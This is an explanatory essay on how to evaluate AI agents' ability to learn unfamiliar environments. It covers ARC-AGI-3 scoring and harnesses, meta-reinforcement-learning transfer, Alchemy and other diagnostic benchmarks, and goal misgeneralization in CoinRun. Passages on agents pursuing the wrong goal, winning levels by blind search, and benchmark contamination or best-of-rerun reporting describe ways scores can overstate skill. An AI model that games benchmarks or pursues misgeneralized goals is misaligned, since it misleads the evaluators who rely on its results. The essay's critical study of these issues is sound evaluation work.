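Their published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour code without being prompted. A random guess would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both colours to the right numbers, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles.

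But the model could have learned the colour code in two ways. Its developer may have trained it on a huge number of similar puzzles, or its training data may just have included ARC material from the web, where the foundation has published hundreds of puzzles and all the winning solutions from 2025. Only the first would have given it intensive practice. The model is about equally likely to use the code in both cases, so its use of the code is very weak evidence that the developer trained it on similar puzzles.

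The evidence that synthetic practice is useful is stronger than the evidence that any particular company relied on it. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, used synthetic puzzles heavily and also trained its model further during the test. With only 4 billion parameters, the model scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, while the runner-up scored 16.5%. The teams' methods differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

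### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. **Task-specific overfitting** means preparing an agent for particular environments and testing it on those same environments. **Domain-specific overfitting** means preparing it for a whole type of environment, for example by training it on thousands of similar environments. In both cases, the preparation can happen in the harness instead of the model. A person who has studied the games can write what they learned into the agent's instructions, and in the extreme case a harness can replay a human player's winning moves.

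"Overfitting" is a loose name for the second kind, because an overfitted model normally does badly on new cases, while an agent that has practised on a million similar games may do well on every new case the family can produce. The foundation objects to this preparation because it wants to measure how well systems handle problems that nobody prepared them for. The objection is right for that purpose, but the same preparation is ordinary training for someone who wants an agent that plays these games well.

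The foundation can prevent most task-specific overfitting by scoring models only on unpublished games. It can also exclude harnesses built for the benchmark from its official results. Training on lookalike games is much harder to rule out, because outside testers can't see what a developer trained its commercial model on.

### Practice as a way of learning to experiment

Practice on a wide family of systems might also teach an agent how to investigate a system. Meta-reinforcement learning aims to do this by training an agent on many tasks and rewarding it for how well it does after exploring each one.

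Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a different causal graph in every episode. Each graph had five variables, one of them hidden, and ten possible arrows. An arrow could be absent, positive or negative, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. The agent first made four interventions, each setting a visible variable to 5, and saw how the other visible variables responded. The environment then set one variable to −5, and the agent had to choose the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it chose.

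The researchers tested the agent, without further training, on 408 graphs that it had never seen, even in relabelled form. The agent earned significantly more reward than one that chose its four interventions at random, so it had learned to pick useful experiments. When a hidden variable confounded the variable that the environment set, the agent also beat one that could only observe. Observation often can't resolve such cases, as in the lamp example.

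The test graphs were close to the training graphs. Any graph has 20 neighbours that differ from it by a single arrow, and nearly all of a test graph's neighbours were available in training. But even if the agent had memorised the training graphs, it would still have had to intervene to find out which graph it was facing, and this is the skill being tested.

The result is therefore good evidence that the agent could experiment on small systems of this kind. It doesn't show whether the agent could do so with other controls or a different schedule, since it always had four interventions followed by one question.

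*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) used a much wider family of environments. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world where objects can transform when they meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they might vanish and a purple cube might appear. Some of these rules are hidden. AdA can attempt a task several times and remembers its earlier attempts.

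AdA's training pool contained 25 billion tasks. It trained for 100 billion steps, and a single attempt takes at least 75, so it can't have tried more than about 5% of the tasks. When tested on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, it improved with further attempts on more than 80% of them. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks did worse on new tasks, which suggests that more variety helps even when the pool already has hundreds of millions of tasks.

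The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand to cover situations that people find intuitive. AdA's median score rose with practice about as fast as the human players' median score. The players reported lag, so their rate of improvement is more informative than their absolute scores.

These hand-written tasks still used the world, objects and controls AdA had trained with. Its failure on one of them, Spacer Tool, shows how much it depended on that training. The player has to use one object to move another. People managed this but AdA didn't, and the team notes that such situations are extremely rare in the world it trained in. AdA had learned to experiment with combinations of objects, but that skill didn't extend to inventing a tool.

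Both studies make it implausible that the agents succeeded by recall. Researchers have to test an agent in a different format to find out whether its skill at experimenting carries over.

### Language agents outside their training environments

Language models might carry skills further because they start with a great deal of general knowledge. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models by reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time and tested them in five. These are the changes in the larger model's score, in percentage points:

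| Trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (tasks in a grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the larger model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in others. The smaller model gained 50.7 points and 3.3 points, respectively. Training helped far more on harder tasks in the same environment than in a different environment. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose by 60 points.

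Results varied widely around the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, which Xi and colleagues attribute to better search queries, a skill both environments require. Training on BabyAI lowered the shopping score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers believe the agent came to rely on the list. Testing only on new BabyAI tasks would not have revealed this reliance, because they provide the list too.

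*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training raised the model's success rate by 20 to 61 points in the environment where it trained. Its success rate in other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons and rose by less than 2 points in the remaining two.

Superficial similarity between two environments was a poor predictor of whether training on one would preserve skill in the other. ALFWorld and the science laboratory SciWorld involve similar handling of objects, but training on ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18% to 10%. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, cut it only to 13%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on an environment damages other skills less if its descriptions are long and its tasks require long plans. They rightly call this evidence indicative, since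 it comes from only four environments.

They then tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training. Compared with training without these details, this raised the combined score in other environments by 6% to 43%, depending on the model version and the training environment. But 14 of the 15 individual scores were still lower than before training.

One study found that training in one environment slightly improved performance in others, while the other found that it slightly reduced it. Their models and methods differ too much to say why. Neither study found a gain in other environments nearly as large as the gain in the training environment, so a large gain there is very weak evidence that an agent has become better at learning new environments.

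Training that rewards exploration looks more promising. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a model attempt each task up to three times and write notes between attempts. They also rewarded early attempts for making later ones succeed. The model trained on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, and the researchers tested it on two others:

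| Training | Cool an object and put it away | Put away two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | 81.0% | 50.2% |

These gains are substantial, but the new chores are similar to the old ones. The model had already practised heating an object and putting it away in the same simulated houses. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to environments of the same kind or relatively similar domains.

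In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed more between training and testing. They collected ten groups of text tasks that require an agent to gather information, including twenty questions, Battleship and Wordle, and trained a model to prefer its own more successful attempts. In some experiments, they left one group out of training and tested the model on it.

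One group was the bandit problem, in which the agent has 20 tries to find out which of several options gives the highest reward. Training on the other nine groups raised the success rate on this problem from 42% to 62%. This is the best evidence here that a language model can apply a general skill at gathering information to a game with different rules. But the bandit group has only one test task, and training on the other groups barely helped on Mastermind, a code-breaking game.

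A language model's pretraining text may also have covered an environment that is supposed to be unseen. Wordle and Battleship, for example, are well known and probably appear in that text. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, and minimal benefit in sparsely covered areas such as abstract logic. Any claim that an environment is unfamiliar to a model therefore has to consider its pretraining text as well as the tasks on which its developer trained it to act.

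### What evaluators can do

*ARC-AGI-3* recommends making private test sets deliberately unlike any public examples, and its own private games follow this advice. This makes practice on imitations of the public games less useful than it would be if both sets came from the same distribution. However, the private games are also harder, so a model's lower score on them could come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both. Outsiders can't inspect the games to judge.

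Leaving whole mechanisms out of training gives a more precise test, but the evaluator has to control the training or know exactly what it contained. Once a generator is public, anyone can train on all twelve mechanisms. The number of test cases can also be misleading. The example with 100 unseen combinations had only two new mechanisms. If the agent happened to find ice easy and gravity switches impossible, the evaluator would learn a lot about those two but little about new mechanisms in general. Leaving out a different pair each time and retraining the agent would give a better estimate, but would take several times as much training.

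Changing the format exposes habits such as relying on BabyAI's list of actions, but it also makes the controls unfamiliar. The evaluator can reduce this problem by letting the agent practise the controls in a room without the tested mechanisms. An agent that still fails there needs help with the interface before its score can be good evidence about causal learning.

Using each test only once prevents later models from training on it, but this is expensive when the games are handmade. Single use also makes scores from different years hard to compare unless the evaluator runs older models on the new test. Companies may have withdrawn those models by then. Even one use carries some risk with a commercial model, because the evaluator has to send the test to the company's servers. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the puzzles they use to test commercial models.

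Developers could also disclose whether they trained on the benchmark, on output from its generator, or on imitations. The disclosure should cover every stage of training. Liu and colleagues found that training their model on Sokoban reduced its WebShop score by 11% if it had first been trained on example runs from WebShop, and by 56% if it had not. Someone who knew only about the Sokoban training would have thought WebShop was new to both versions. Even honest disclosure has limits, since a model that generates its own training puzzles may imitate a benchmark without being asked to.

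**A matched comparison measures the advantage of familiarity directly.** The evaluator builds two sets of environments, one from the suspected family and one from a new family, and runs both the agent and a reference player that has practised on neither. The reference player shows whether one set is simply harder. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Player | Suspected family | New family | Difference |
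|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Reference player | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

The new family is about 5 points harder for the reference player, so the other 25 points of the agent's drop are probably due to familiarity. The agent still succeeds 60% of the time in the new family, which is the figure to use for claims about unfamiliar environments.

With 50 separate environments for each of the four scores, the standard error of the 25-point estimate is about 13 points, which is too large for a firm conclusion. With 200 for each, it falls to about 6. Finding a reference player is harder. A second language model may have had the same practice as the first, and people may find different things difficult. One solution is to train two copies of an open model in the same way, except that only one practises on the family. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so the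 size of its advantage will usually remain uncertain.

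## Finding out why an agent passed or failed

An agent that fails in an unfamiliar environment may have misread the screen, run uninformative experiments, drawn the wrong conclusion from informative ones, lost track of what it had learned, planned badly or pursued the wrong goal. All of these can produce the same score. A pass is ambiguous too, since an agent can sometimes win by trying everything.

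### Replacing one part at a time

To find out which part of a task caused an agent to fail, the evaluator can do one part for it and run the test again. If the score rises sharply, that part was limiting the agent's performance.

| What the evaluator supplies | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The true rules | The agent now succeeds | It can plan, but it hadn't learned the rules |
| The true rules | The agent still fails | It plans badly, misreads the screen or pursues the wrong goal |
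| Results of well-chosen experiments | The agent now succeeds | It can draw conclusions but chose poor experiments |
| Results of well-chosen experiments | The agent still fails, but succeeds with the rules | It can't infer the rules from good data |
| The goal | The agent now succeeds | It knew how the environment works but not what counts as success |
| A symbolic description in place of pixels | The agent now succeeds | It had misread the screen |
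| Notes from earlier steps | The agent now succeeds | It had lost track of what it had seen |

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a puzzle about a network of lights, with and without telling them the rules. Toggling one light can change others, depending on logical rules, and the agent has 200 steps to turn them all on. Without the rules, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, succeeded in 44% of runs, and people in 82%. With the rules in the prompt, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, so they could plan but hadn't discovered the rules on their own.

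Xu and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main difficulty throughout their benchmark, but this comparison comes only from the lights environment. In another environment, the agent runs a power grid for up to 120 days within a budget, and people succeeded in only 25% of runs. Planning could easily be part of the difficulty there.

A control can also mislead if the agent can't use the help in the form it gets. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) found that in dialogue and narrative settings, causal knowledge became useful to language-model agents when it came in a form they could act on at the moment of decision. If an agent still fails when given the true rules, the evaluator should try presenting the rules differently before blaming the agent's planning.

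One fault can also hide another. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) separately measures how well seven multimodal models read a grid, apply the rules and plan several moves ahead. One model's main weakness was locating cells by their coordinates, but planning failures hid this in the overall success rates. Training that model on the weak stage improved every later stage, including the main task, while training it on finished solutions did not, which strongly supports the diagnosis.

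An evaluator should therefore try some controls together. Five controls allow 32 combinations, so it is often easier to give the agent all five kinds of help at first and then remove one at a time.

### Alchemy

DeepMind's *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is an early and unusually thorough example. It introduced a game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron to score. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Hidden rules, called the chemistry, determine what each potion does to each stone.

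The game draws one of 167,424 chemistries for each episode and keeps it for ten trials, each with three new stones and twelve new potions. Some principles hold in every chemistry. For example, the green and red potions always have opposite effects.

Wang and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning agents, IMPALA and VMPO, on a 3D version of the game. They also trained VMPO on a symbolic version, which replaces images and movement with a list of features and a few simple actions. These are the average scores per episode:

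| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Program that infers the chemistry ideally from its observations | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Program that tries random potions until a stone is worth 15 | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

After more than four million training episodes, the agents did about as well in 3D as a program that ignores the chemistry. Replacing the pixels with symbols made no difference, so perception alone couldn't explain the failure.

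The researchers then trained VMPO with extra information. In one condition, the agent received all the chemistries still consistent with what it had seen. In another, it received the true chemistry.

| Extra information | Symbolic version | 3D version | 3D version with a symbolic description added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155.4 | 156.2 | Close to the random program |
| Chemistries still possible | Much higher | Somewhat higher | Approaching the ideal program |
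| True chemistry | Very close to the ideal program | Somewhat higher | Approaching the ideal program |

An ideal reasoner could work out the set of possible chemistries from the agent's own observations, so the jump in the symbolic version suggests that the agent failed to infer it. The original agent's behavior supports this. Its moves revealed the chemistry well enough, but it used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, while the ideal program used fewer. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) judges exploration in Alchemy in a similar way, by giving the data an agent collected to an ideal reasoner and measuring how well the reasoner predicts other transformations.

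In the 3D version, giving the agent the symbolic description alone did not improve its performance, and giving it the chemistry alone helped only somewhat, but giving it both raised its performance most of the way to the maximum. An evaluator who tested each control separately would have underestimated both.

The first controls showed which step failed, but not why. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained VMPO to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present, in addition to playing. In the symbolic version, its score then approached the ideal program's without any extra information during the test. The agent could apparently learn to infer the chemistry once it better represented the objects in front of it.

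### The same game with language models

Each condition in the 2021 study required training a new agent. With a language model, the evaluator can give the same model help by changing the prompt. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4o this way in a text version of Alchemy.

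Without help, only Gemini and o4-mini beat the random program, and no model improved significantly between the first trial and the last five. The researchers then told the models the general principles that hold in every chemistry, but nothing specific to the current one. Scores rose dramatically for every model except Gemini, whose score rose slightly. Evidently, much of the difficulty was not knowing what kind of rule to look for. Supplying only the complete chemistry would not have revealed this.

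Asking the models to summarise what they had learned after each trial also raised all four scores, and every model except o4-mini then improved significantly during the episode. The full history was already in the prompt, so the models hadn't lost any information. Writing the summaries probably helped them work out what the history meant. With only ten episodes per condition, smaller differences between models are unreliable.

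Sawyer and colleagues also changed the chemistry halfway through without warning. When given summaries and some of the general principles, Gemini and Claude recovered fully. GPT-4o had learned the first chemistry well, but after the change it did no better than the random program. Without this help, Gemini's and Claude's scores collapsed too. The models in AutumnBench had similar trouble giving up rules that the evidence contradicted.

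### Tracing where an investigation stops

If the simulator can calculate the effect of every possible action, an evaluator can also learn a lot from the record of a single run. In one part of the *ACED* benchmark (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has started to fail. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find a repair. The researchers checked whether each agent tested a control that acts on the cause, whether it ever ran a setting that works, and whether it then recommended that setting.

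Agents that ran a working repair almost always recommended it, so few failures came from the final decision. Most open-weight models tested a relevant control by itself in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually found the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have a more specific weakness. It repaired 61% of systems in which two controls work mainly as a pair, but only 6% (one of 18 runs) of those in which two independent causes each explain part of the loss. The agent may stop when the output has partly recovered, which would resemble the early stopping that Yang and colleagues found in CausaLab. Telling the agent that there are two causes would test this explanation.

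A second part of the benchmark gives the agent a causal question to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on this part, with up to 90% of its answers correct, but it almost never repaired a failing system. It was much better at using evidence to answer a question it was given than at deciding what to investigate.

### A wrong goal or a wrong model?

Some agents fail even though they can navigate the environment. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

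During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agents could not tell which of the two earned the reward. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

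A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the relocated coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often a player would touch it by accident.

**To tell whether an agent has a wrong goal or a wrong model, the evaluator should change the obstacles and the possible goals independently.** An agent with a wrong model of the game misjudges jumps or gets stuck wherever it is heading. An agent with only a wrong goal keeps reaching the same kind of place and finds a new route when the obstacles move. If the agent understands language, the evaluator can also tell it the goal. If it then does much better, it already knew enough about the environment.

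Changing the possible goals can also show which one the agent is pursuing. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it reached it, so it was just moving right.

They also express the distinction as a calculation. For a path τ through a grid, they compare two probabilities:

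$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_g P(\tau \mid g)\,P(g) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d P(\tau \mid d)\,P(d)$$

We can compare the probability of the player's path if the player is heading for some square g with its probability if the player follows some fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it. If the first probability is larger but the reward is low, the player is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

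The calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that players that walked straight to the goal's old location were pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for players that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers scripted all these paths, and they acknowledge that the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The same path can still have several explanations. An agent that runs past a coin may not be pursuing coins, or it may fail to recognise a coin in an unusual place. The evaluator can check recognition separately, for example by testing whether the agent's internal states distinguish screens with a coin from screens without one.

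### Winning levels by trying everything

An agent can also pass while learning very little about causes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, StochasticGoose won the 2025 contest, completing 18 levels of three private games and scoring 12.58%.

Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes an agent with a small neural network that learns to predict whether an action will change the picture, but not what the change will be. The agent favours actions that are likely to cause a change. It discards the network and its record of earlier moves at each new level, so nothing it learned on one level can help with the next.

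The entry described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) explores without learning a model. It divides the picture into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as something to click. It also keeps a map of every screen it has seen and the actions it has tried on each. When it has tried all the promising actions on one screen, it takes the shortest known route to a screen with a promising action it hasn't tried.

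ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results, including those of a language model that wrote code to play the games:

| Entry | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Graph search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs for each level with the number people need. If a person needs 40 actions and an agent needs 4,000, the agent gets about 1% for that level. The language model completed fewer than half as many levels as the graph search but scored more than twice as high, because it used far fewer actions.

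Counting actions reveals blind search because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with each step. In one public game, the graph search needed a median of 124 actions for the first level and 3,200 for the second, and never solved the third. A player that had learned how the objects work could use that knowledge on the next level.

A bug also hurt the graph search's performance in the contest by sending it round in loops. In Rudakov and colleagues' runs without the bug, it solved a median of 16 private levels and 14 public ones, out of 52 in total, even though it has no model of what any object does.

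However, a low action count doesn't prove that an agent understands the environment. ARC Prize acknowledges that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search, and the graph search needed only 39 actions for the first level of one private game. An agent that has practised on similar games may also need few actions. Where extra actions carry no penalty, as in a fast simulator, trying everything may even be sensible.

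A more direct check is to add an irrelevant object that changes at every step, such as a ticking clock in the middle of the screen, which a person would soon ignore. Every action then changes the picture, so StochasticGoose's predictions become useless. Every screen also looks new, so the graph search can't recognise a place it has already explored.

### Baselines every report needs

Random play shows how much an agent could achieve by luck, so it should get as many actions as the agent. It is often competitive. With 4,000 actions per game, it solved six of the private preview levels, one more than the language model. In Alchemy, the random program beat IMPALA.

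Exhaustive search tests whether an agent could win without understanding the environment. If a program like the graph search wins within the agent's budget, the agent's win is weak evidence that it learned the rules. The evaluator should then reduce the budget or enlarge the environment.

A learner without causal structure shows how far an agent can get on correlations and rewards alone. For the failing production systems, Chen and colleagues wrote a procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them. In a game, an agent trained directly on reward can serve as this baseline. An agent that only matches the baseline may still have a causal model, but its score isn't evidence of one.

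The score of a baseline agent given the true model is an estimate of the best possible score, provided the agent can plan. The program that had the exact code of every AutumnBench world still scored below the human score, so the evaluator should describe how the baseline plans. Including an ideal learner that starts without the rules also helps. In Alchemy, the ideal learner scored only 4.1 points less than the program that knew the chemistry, so having to discover the rules does not explain a low score.

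The evaluator can then place an agent's score S between the random score and the true-model score:

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{true model}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

For VMPO in the 3D version of Alchemy, this is (156.2 − 145.7) / (288.5 − 145.7), or about 7%. Dividing its score by the top score alone would give 54%, which is misleading because the random program would get 51%.

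## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: one test followed from launch to perfect scores

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI models scored less than 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Better models account for much of the rise, and better harnesses for much of the rest. Separating their effects requires some knowledge of the test's rules.

### Format and sets

Each game has a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action, or click on a cell. The prompt tells it to win but not how. The game changes only in response to the agent's actions, so the agent can think for as long as it likes between moves.

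Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine mechanics learned earlier. The 25 public games have 6 to 10 levels each, 183 in total.

Besides checking that the games differed from one another and resisted random play, the foundation divided them into three sets:

| Set | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers |
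| Fully private | 55 | Scoring an offline contest |

The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and different from them. They also outnumber the public games by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. Official scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set.

### How the score works

For each level that the agent completes, the score compares a human baseline of h actions with the agent's a actions:

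$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 earns 25%. A level that the agent doesn't complete earns nothing. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game's score is the weighted average. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
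|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 6.46 / 15, or 43%. If it had completed the last level in 50 actions, it would have scored 76%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. The overall score is the average across games.

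The text of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, caps a level's score at 115%, but the paper's formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's online documentation also caps the level score at 1.15, so the text is probably right. Using the formula instead would raise the score in the example above only from 43% to 44%.

The difference is larger near the top of the scale. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on levels 1 to 4. With the 115% cap, it can take 19% more actions than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100% for the game. With the squared version, it could take 67% more. Either way, an agent can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a perfect score as requiring this.

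### What 100% means for people

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it. At launch, it was the number taken by the second-best player, but the foundation found that this let luck affect the score. In one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and it could rule out the shortest solution. On April 14, the foundation switched to the median and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, which together added about half a percentage point to scores.

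At launch, ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%" and gave 0.26% for frontier AI. This comparison is misleading because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed. According to the foundation's data, people completed the public games, which are the easier ones, in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In two of these games, all but two of the people who tried failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

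A forum post by momom2 goes further and accuses the foundation of designing the score to guarantee high human results and punish anything lower, making it nearly a pass-or-fail test of matching the best human. The complaint about the human figure is fair, but the rest is exaggerated, since an agent that takes 50% more actions than the baseline still earns 44%.

The squaring also can't explain why the early models scored below 1%, because they hardly solved the games at all. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median on a level, so any completed level earns about 4% or more. A model that scores 0.5% overall must therefore have failed levels that carry at least 87% of the weight.

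### Spring and summer: scores without a special harness

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private set, with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok-4.20 (0.10%). Karten's *Continual Harness* notes that the best official score at the end of June was still only 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

All these models played under the same conditions, with a short generic prompt and no tools supplied by the foundation. The foundation argued that scores from a harness made for these games would partly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

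It also had some results to support this policy. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of the game. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

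The foundation concluded that the models could perceive the grid and use the controls well enough, and the TR87 result supports this. It also concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The example is poor evidence for the second conclusion, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, and the harness still carried over to it. BP35 may be a harder game, since only 2 of 14 people solved it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

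Other harnesses raised scores on launch day. Symbolica (2026) had one model direct several others, each of which played for a while and sent back a short summary. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36% on the public games this way, for $1,005. Without the harness, it scored 0.25% and cost $8,900.

### OpenAI's reply

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly at the games even though it had completed Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

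OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other used compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long, instead of deleting old moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't report the effect of each setting separately.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its argument is good. Neither setting contains information about the games, and both are part of the products that people use. A test of learning also needs the learner to remember what it has learned, because failing when its memory keeps being erased doesn't show that it can't learn.

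The official harness still usefully tested the model's stated theory of the game. The model kept only what it wrote down, so its score depended on whether it could put its understanding into a few useful notes. A stated theory can omit some of what a model has learned, as GPT-5.2's did in the crystal laboratory.

### Perfect scores on the public games

Meanwhile, developers were building more elaborate harnesses. The foundation lists them separately from the official results, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. These are some of the results on the public games:

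| Date (2026) | System | Approach | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9 | TELL | Keeps confirmed knowledge in a memory file | 43.9% | $1,406 |
| May 4 | DreamTeam | Six agents share files and a program that simulates the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| May 15 | OpenClaw | General agent with memory and code | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| July 1 | OPINE-World | One agent acts while another rewrites and tests a simulation | 78.4% | $1,040 |
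| July 15 | baseline1 | Writes and checks a simulation, then plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| July 19 | Retrodict | Must explain the recorded history before it acts | 99.9% | $654 |
| July 29 | Tycho | Can ask a builder for a tested simulation | 100% | $2,986 |

Many of the best systems have the model write the rules as a program and test them against the record, which is close to an explicit procedure for learning a causal model. But DreamTeam also used a simulation and scored 38%, so the procedure isn't enough for a high score. The systems also used different models, and later entries could use better ones, so the table can't show how much any single idea contributed.

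Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report results for Schema, the harness that cancels its plan when a prediction fails. It scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Three harnesses have therefore produced three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games |
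|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

For the Schema figures, Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. This would raise the average even if the second run were no stronger than the first. A player that got 100% in half of its runs and 0% in the others would average 50% with one run per game and 75% with the reruns. Reruns can't account for the whole rise from 38% to 95%, however. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently work out the rules of most of these games, but it did so reliably only when the harness made it write them down and test them.

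In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO had completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100%. It used Claude Opus 5, which had a baseline score of 30%. NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips, then connected it to the games with a different set of tools. AVO is therefore stronger evidence than Schema against the claim that successful harnesses only suit one test.

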